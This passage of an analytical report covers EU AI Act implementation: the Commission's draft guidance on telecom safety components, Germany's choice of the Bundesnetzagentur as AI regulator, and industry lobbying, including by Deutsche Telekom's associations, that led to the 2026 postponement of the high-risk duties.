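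None of the examples in the Commission's draft covers AI that reroutes calls during an outage, and the closest ones support different answers. The Commission counts an intelligent traffic control system as high-risk partly because its failure could obstruct ambulances, though the system also prevents collisions. It excludes AI that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid because the link to harm is not direct enough, even though a wrong forecast could disrupt supply. It also excludes a system that warns of impending power cuts, partly because a human operator decides what to do. That reason would not apply to AI that reroutes calls by itself. On the whole, the draft suggests that such AI is not high-risk, but an authority could use the Act's definition to justify classifying it as high-risk.

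The draft is close to the first two of the three exclusions of October 2025, since it requires a direct link to physical harm, but it does not include the third. The Commission treats cameras, radar and drone control systems that guard the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk, although their main purpose is to keep third parties out. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a telecom site.

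The associations did less well on radio equipment. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by a compliance software company, quotes a passage in which the Commission rejects the narrow reading and says that a manufacturer's option to assess its own product "does not affect the classification". A router's intrusion detector might still not be classified as high-risk, as the associations wanted, because the draft ties the purpose of a safety component to preventing physical harm.

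The requirement that a company be a designated critical entity goes beyond anything in the October paper. It would help smaller operators most, since a company of Deutsche Telekom's size is more likely to be designated. Modulos doubts that the requirement has a clear basis in the Act. The requirement also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how the rules apply because, as McCann FitzGerald point out, companies need not tell their AI suppliers whether they have been designated.

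The draft's overlap with the associations' requests is weak evidence that the associations influenced it. Recital 55 had excluded cybersecurity tools since 2024, and electricity companies had similar reasons to want a narrow test. The associations had also asked first for a change to the Act, and guidelines, unlike the Act, do not bind courts or national authorities.

The draft may still change. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the digital rights group CDT Europe, in its reply to the consultation, urged the Commission to avoid readings that are too broad or too narrow.

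### Germany's implementing law

The Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities, which each member state had to name by August 2025. Bitkom started lobbying early on Germany's choice. On 24 March 2024, eleven days after the European Parliament approved the Act, it sent a 12-page statement to the Chancellery and the ministries for justice, digital affairs and the economy, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister.

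In the entry, Bitkom asked the government to name the authorities quickly and to write a clear, practical law that favours innovation and neither duplicates nor contradicts existing rules for particular sectors. It also wanted Germany to stay as consistent as possible with other EU countries and not to exploit the available powers to intervene in the market. The entry does not name a preferred authority.

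The government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency. The cabinet approved its bill on 11 February 2026, and the Bundestag took it up for a final vote on 11 June. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, then gave its consent (Pappelbaum, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*). The law has been in force since 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline.

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible unless the law names another body. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in the financial business of the companies it oversees, existing product safety authorities remain responsible for their sectors, and the states supervise AI in their own public bodies. This fits Bitkom's wish to avoid duplication.

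Bitkom twice called the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur "pragmatic", but it had reservations. In *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, doubted that just over 60 additional staff could do the work unless the authorities used AI themselves. He also feared that a shortage of approved testing bodies would delay products. He wanted regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision, to give answers within 30 days. By June, Bitkom's main worry was the states. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom's management warned that the 16 states could each interpret the Act differently, and called for binding coordination.

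Bitkom probably had little effect on the choice of main authority. DIHK, the national body of the chambers of commerce, also supported the Bundesnetzagentur for that role, and nothing in Bitkom's register entry shows that Bitkom had asked for it. Bitkom plainly did not get what it wanted on speed.

The choice gives Deutsche Telekom a regulator it already knows. The Bundesnetzagentur also regulates Germany's telecom market, including the terms on which competitors can use Deutsche Telekom's networks. Its new AI role covers both disputed areas, critical infrastructure and radio equipment, as the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced when the law took effect. The agency knows how networks fail and how outages affect emergency calls, so it is better placed than most authorities to judge the rerouting case. Once the high-risk duties apply, Deutsche Telekom will first have to satisfy the agency's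 interpretation of "safety component" in Germany, although the EU Court of Justice has the final word.

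## 2025 and 2026: the campaign to postpone the high-risk rules

The disputes over safety components would have become urgent on 2 August 2026 if the EU had not postponed the Annex III duties. Bitkom, Connect Europe and GSMA had all asked for a delay, on different terms. They argued mainly that the harmonised standards were late.

### Why late standards put the dates in doubt

The high-risk duties mostly describe results, not methods. For example, a provider must make its system accurate and robust enough for its purpose, but the Act does not specify which tests are sufficient. Harmonised standards provide this detail. They are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them has to choose its own methods and defend them to the authorities.

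In June 2025, Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* reported that the standards were behind schedule. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC officially had until August 2025 to finish them, but internal estimates from their joint committee on AI put the first standards in mid-2026 and the full set no earlier than December 2026. Companies would therefore have had at most a few weeks between the first standards and the first deadline, and would then have had to comply for at least four months without the full set.

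DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) exaggerated when it called compliance "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities. Bitkom acknowledged in a footnote that companies can demonstrate compliance by other methods, though possibly at a higher cost. The Commission can also issue specifications under Article 41 as a fallback. Bitkom wanted to delete that article because it thought the fallback discouraged companies from investing in standards, but deleting it would have made companies even more dependent on the standards that Bitkom complained were late.

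### Bitkom's request for two years

Bitkom asked for the duties under both annexes, and the fines, to be delayed by at least 24 months. That would have moved the Annex III duties to August 2028 and the Annex I duties to August 2029. Bitkom argued that a company often needs more than 12 months to comply with a single standard, and that the high-risk duties would involve around 35 standards.

Bitkom took the 12-month figure from an article by the AI standards specialist Robert Kilian and two co-authors. Kilian was not a neutral observer, since a few weeks later he signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause on behalf of the German AI Association, but the figure may still be right. Companies can work on several standards at once, and Bitkom noted that some of the 35 refer to each other. If the full set had arrived in December 2026 and companies had needed a year, a delay of 16 months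 would have been enough for Annex III. Bitkom's case for 24 months assumes that 35 standards take much longer than one, which is plausible, but Bitkom gave no estimate for the full set.

The open letter, dated 3 July 2025, came from the heads of 46 companies and associations, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. They wanted the two-year pause to cover general-purpose models too, although those rules were due to apply within a month. The Commission had already indicated in June that it might pause the law if the compliance tools were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

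### What the telecom associations asked for

In the October 2025 joint paper that also contained their argument on safety components, Connect Europe and GSMA asked for the high-risk provisions to be postponed by one year, half the delay Bitkom wanted. If applied to both annexes, this would have moved the start dates to August 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. Neither Bitkom's figure nor theirs shows how long a delay Deutsche Telekom itself wanted. The two associations also asked for AI standards that fit existing ones, such as the ISO standards for quality and risk management.

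The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), the high-risk duties under Annex III would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and those under Annex I 12 months after. If the tools were late, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

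The two telecom associations called the delay "sensible" the same day, in Connect Europe and the GSMA's *Telecoms industry backs the Digital Omnibus as a first step* (2025). They were more interested in the ePrivacy rules, which they wanted the Commission to repeal. On 15 December Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) followed with a short paper on the AI proposal alone, containing three requests about timing:

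- The high-risk duties should apply one year after standards and guidelines are in place. The Commission had offered six months for Annex III.
- Both annexes should have the same cut-off date, August 2028.
- Lawmakers should approve the amendment quickly, and the Commission should propose the new dates separately from the rest.

The first two requests changed nothing for Annex I, because the Commission had already offered 12 months and a final date in August 2028, but they were substantial for Annex III. The associations had asked for a 12-month delay in October, and in December they asked for up to 24 months.

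If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the standards were ready, its own proposal would have started the Annex III duties in June 2027 and the Annex I duties in December 2027. The associations' plan would have started both in December 2027. If the standards had been ready only in September 2027, the full year the associations requested would have run past the August 2028 cut-off they also requested. Their paper does not resolve this conflict.

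The request for a full year was reasonable, since a company can hardly adapt its procedures to a standard that is still changing. The case for a common date is weaker. The Annex I duties start later because they have to fit in with existing product approvals, which is no reason to delay the rules on hiring software until the same date. A common date would, however, simplify planning for a company that has both kinds of system, such as an operator that buys hiring software and sells routers.

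### The push for a separate vote

In its February 2026 *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package*, Bitkom again asked for 24 months for both annexes, but now stressed that the new dates should be fixed. It objected to the six months for Annex III, and to a timetable that the Commission could trigger by itself, because companies could not plan around it. Connect Europe and GSMA accepted linking the timetable to standards but wanted a longer interval, while Bitkom wanted to drop the link.

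All three wanted lawmakers to deal with the dates separately. Bitkom pointed out that EU laws had taken an average of 20 months to negotiate in the previous parliamentary term, and that the AI Act had taken 39 months from proposal to publication. It suggested putting the two relevant points of the proposal into a separate text and using Parliament's urgent procedure, Rule 170, so that lawmakers could discuss the rest at a normal pace.

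DIGITALEUROPE gave a more strategic reason, saying it feared lawmakers would rush the whole package through to save the delay and lock in a weak reform. With the delay already secured, industry could press for larger changes without a deadline. Groups that wanted to keep the Act unchanged therefore had reason to prefer the single package.

DIGITALEUROPE also thought companies needed at least 12 months after standards were published, and wanted December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates. CCIA Europe, a tech industry association, wanted the same two dates, but fixed and with no link to standards. According to Niestadt, the small-business association SMEunited instead wanted the duties to wait for standards and official guidance.

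Bitkom's paper also asked for more time to comply with the transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content. The Commission had offered six more months, but only to providers of systems already on the market. Bitkom wanted 12 months for both providers and companies that use the systems, and for new systems as well as existing ones.

### How the amendment passed

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's two lead committees agreed on theirs five days later. Talks between the institutions failed on 29 April, but a nine-hour session on 7 May produced a deal, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Parliament approved the deal in June, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment appeared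 in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk deadline.

The table compares the dates. The October request is shown as if it applied equally to both annexes.

| Text | Annex III duties apply | Annex I duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Act as adopted in 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
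| Bitkom, June 2025 | August 2028 or later | August 2029 or later |
| Connect Europe and the GSMA, October 2025 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | 6 months after standards, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after standards, 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Connect Europe and the GSMA, December 2025 | 12 months after standards, August 2028 at the latest | 12 months after standards, August 2028 at the latest |
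| Bitkom, February 2026 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| Amendment, July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months and the Annex I duties by 12. The telecom associations had asked in October for 12 months on both. Bitkom had wanted 24 months on both, but it did get fixed dates.

Lawmakers did not adopt the telecom associations' main request from December, a guaranteed year between the completion of standards and the start of the high-risk duties. Any standard finished after 2 December 2026 leaves providers of Annex III systems less than a year before their duties begin. In February, DIGITALEUROPE expected several standards only in late 2026 or 2027, so some will probably be finished after that date.

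Even so, companies lost little when lawmakers dropped the link to standards. In the Commission's proposal, the link could only bring the duties forward, because the final dates applied whether or not the standards were ready. Lawmakers fixed those final dates and so gave companies the longest delay the Commission had offered, without conditions, which is exactly what CCIA Europe had requested.

Lawmakers also refused to set a common date for the two annexes, but they cut the gap between them from 12 months to eight. The associations got the quick approval they wanted, but only just, and they did not get the separate vote. The amendment's full title, quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that the same regulation also changed EU laws on civil aviation and machinery.

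The change on machinery relates to another request Bitkom made in both papers, that the high-risk requirements for all Annex I products reach companies through the existing product laws instead of applying alongside them. According to AI Law Wiki, lawmakers agreed to remove the overlap for machinery after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the amendment's changes as "more cosmetic than real". Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argued that the EU had only gained time. DIGITALEUROPE had warned of a similar outcome in February.

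### Deutsche Telekom in its own name

Deutsche Telekom did not sign the July 2025 letter organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative. The initiative's published list of signatories, which has since grown to 58 names, includes Ralph Dommermuth of United Internet, a German competitor, but nobody from Deutsche Telekom. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, had signed the 2023 letter against Parliament's version of the Act. The company may have signed a less prominent letter in 2025, or seen no need to sign one while its associations were making the same case.

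Höttges criticised European regulation several times in 2026, but mostly on subjects other than the AI Act. In March, at a Berlin event on competition policy, he blamed EU antitrust rules for holding back AI and data networks and argued that Europe needs larger technology companies, according to Devdiscourse's *EU Antitrust Regulations Stifle AI Innovation, Says Deutsche Telekom CEO*. At the shareholders' meeting that spring, he attacked European "microregulation", a term that could refer to the AI Act or equally to most of telecom law, as reported in Mobile Europe's *DT ‘an anchor of dependability in an uncertain world’*.

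At the Hannover Messe trade fair in April 2026, Merz said he wanted to free industrial AI from the "overly restrictive straitjacket" of EU regulation, and Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, thought the Commission's proposed changes too limited, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). Höttges gave a keynote at the fair and appeared with both of them. Langkamp's account for the company, *Tim Höttges at Hannover Messe*, covers investment, data centres and digital sovereignty. Neither it nor Deutsche Telekom's *Hanover Trade Fair 2026* (2026) contains any criticism of the AI rules. Both are summaries, so Höttges may have said more, but they are poor support for attributing Merz's criticism to him.

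In September, after the delay had become law, Höttges warned of a "skepticism bubble" around AI at the company's Digital X event in Cologne, according to Deutsche Telekom (2026). He was complaining about public attitudes, and none of these statements includes a request for a delay.

On its compliance page, by contrast, Deutsche Telekom promises to "dutifully implement the EU AI Act" and describes an interdisciplinary team for the purpose. Everything the company uses or sells has to pass a privacy and security assessment, which since 2020 has included an ethics check for AI. The page still gives August 2026 and August 2027 as the dates for the high-risk duties.

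Preparing for a law is compatible with belonging to associations that want it postponed. A company that prepares early may gain less from a delay than its slower competitors. But without standards, Deutsche Telekom could not be sure its preparations would satisfy an authority, so it also had some interest in the delay.

### The objections and the associations' reply

Civil society groups and trade unions opposed the amendment before the Commission published it. In a public letter, they called on the EU to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act, the GDPR or the ePrivacy rules. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and to several other changes, including weaker duties to train staff in AI. In the Commission's consultation, NGOs and individual citizens saw no need to change the timetable, according to Niestadt.

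Critics could also point out that the Commission had done little to assess the harm the delay might cause. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it carried out no separate impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were "technical in nature". That is a weak justification for postponing protections in hiring, credit and policing. There is no matching estimate of what a job applicant might lose if a faulty system rejected them during the delay.

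Some effects will also outlast the delay, because the Act has a legacy clause. As DIGITALEUROPE describes it, systems on the market before the duties apply can stay in use without complying unless the provider substantially modifies them. A hiring tool launched in October 2027, which would have had to comply under the original timetable, could remain exempt under the new one for as long as its provider leaves it largely unchanged. The Commission's proposal extended the clause to later copies of the same model. Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE both wanted that extension written into the Act's articles to make it more secure.

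The associations barely responded to such objections. They came closest in the October paper, where Connect Europe and the GSMA wrote that a one-year delay would give companies time to adapt while ensuring that the protection of fundamental rights was not "compromised". They did not explain how. They could have argued that the GDPR and anti-discrimination law would still apply to a hiring tool during the delay, and that rushed compliance without standards might protect people badly. Both arguments have some force, but people would still lack the protection of the AI Act's specific duties on testing, documentation and human oversight.

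The lack of technical standards also doesn't justify postponing every duty that the amendment delayed. It is the strongest reason for delaying the duties of providers, which have to test and document their systems. The Act also requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and employers need no technical standard to do that. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for this duty, which would have been one of the easier parts of the Act for Deutsche Telekom to carry out on time.
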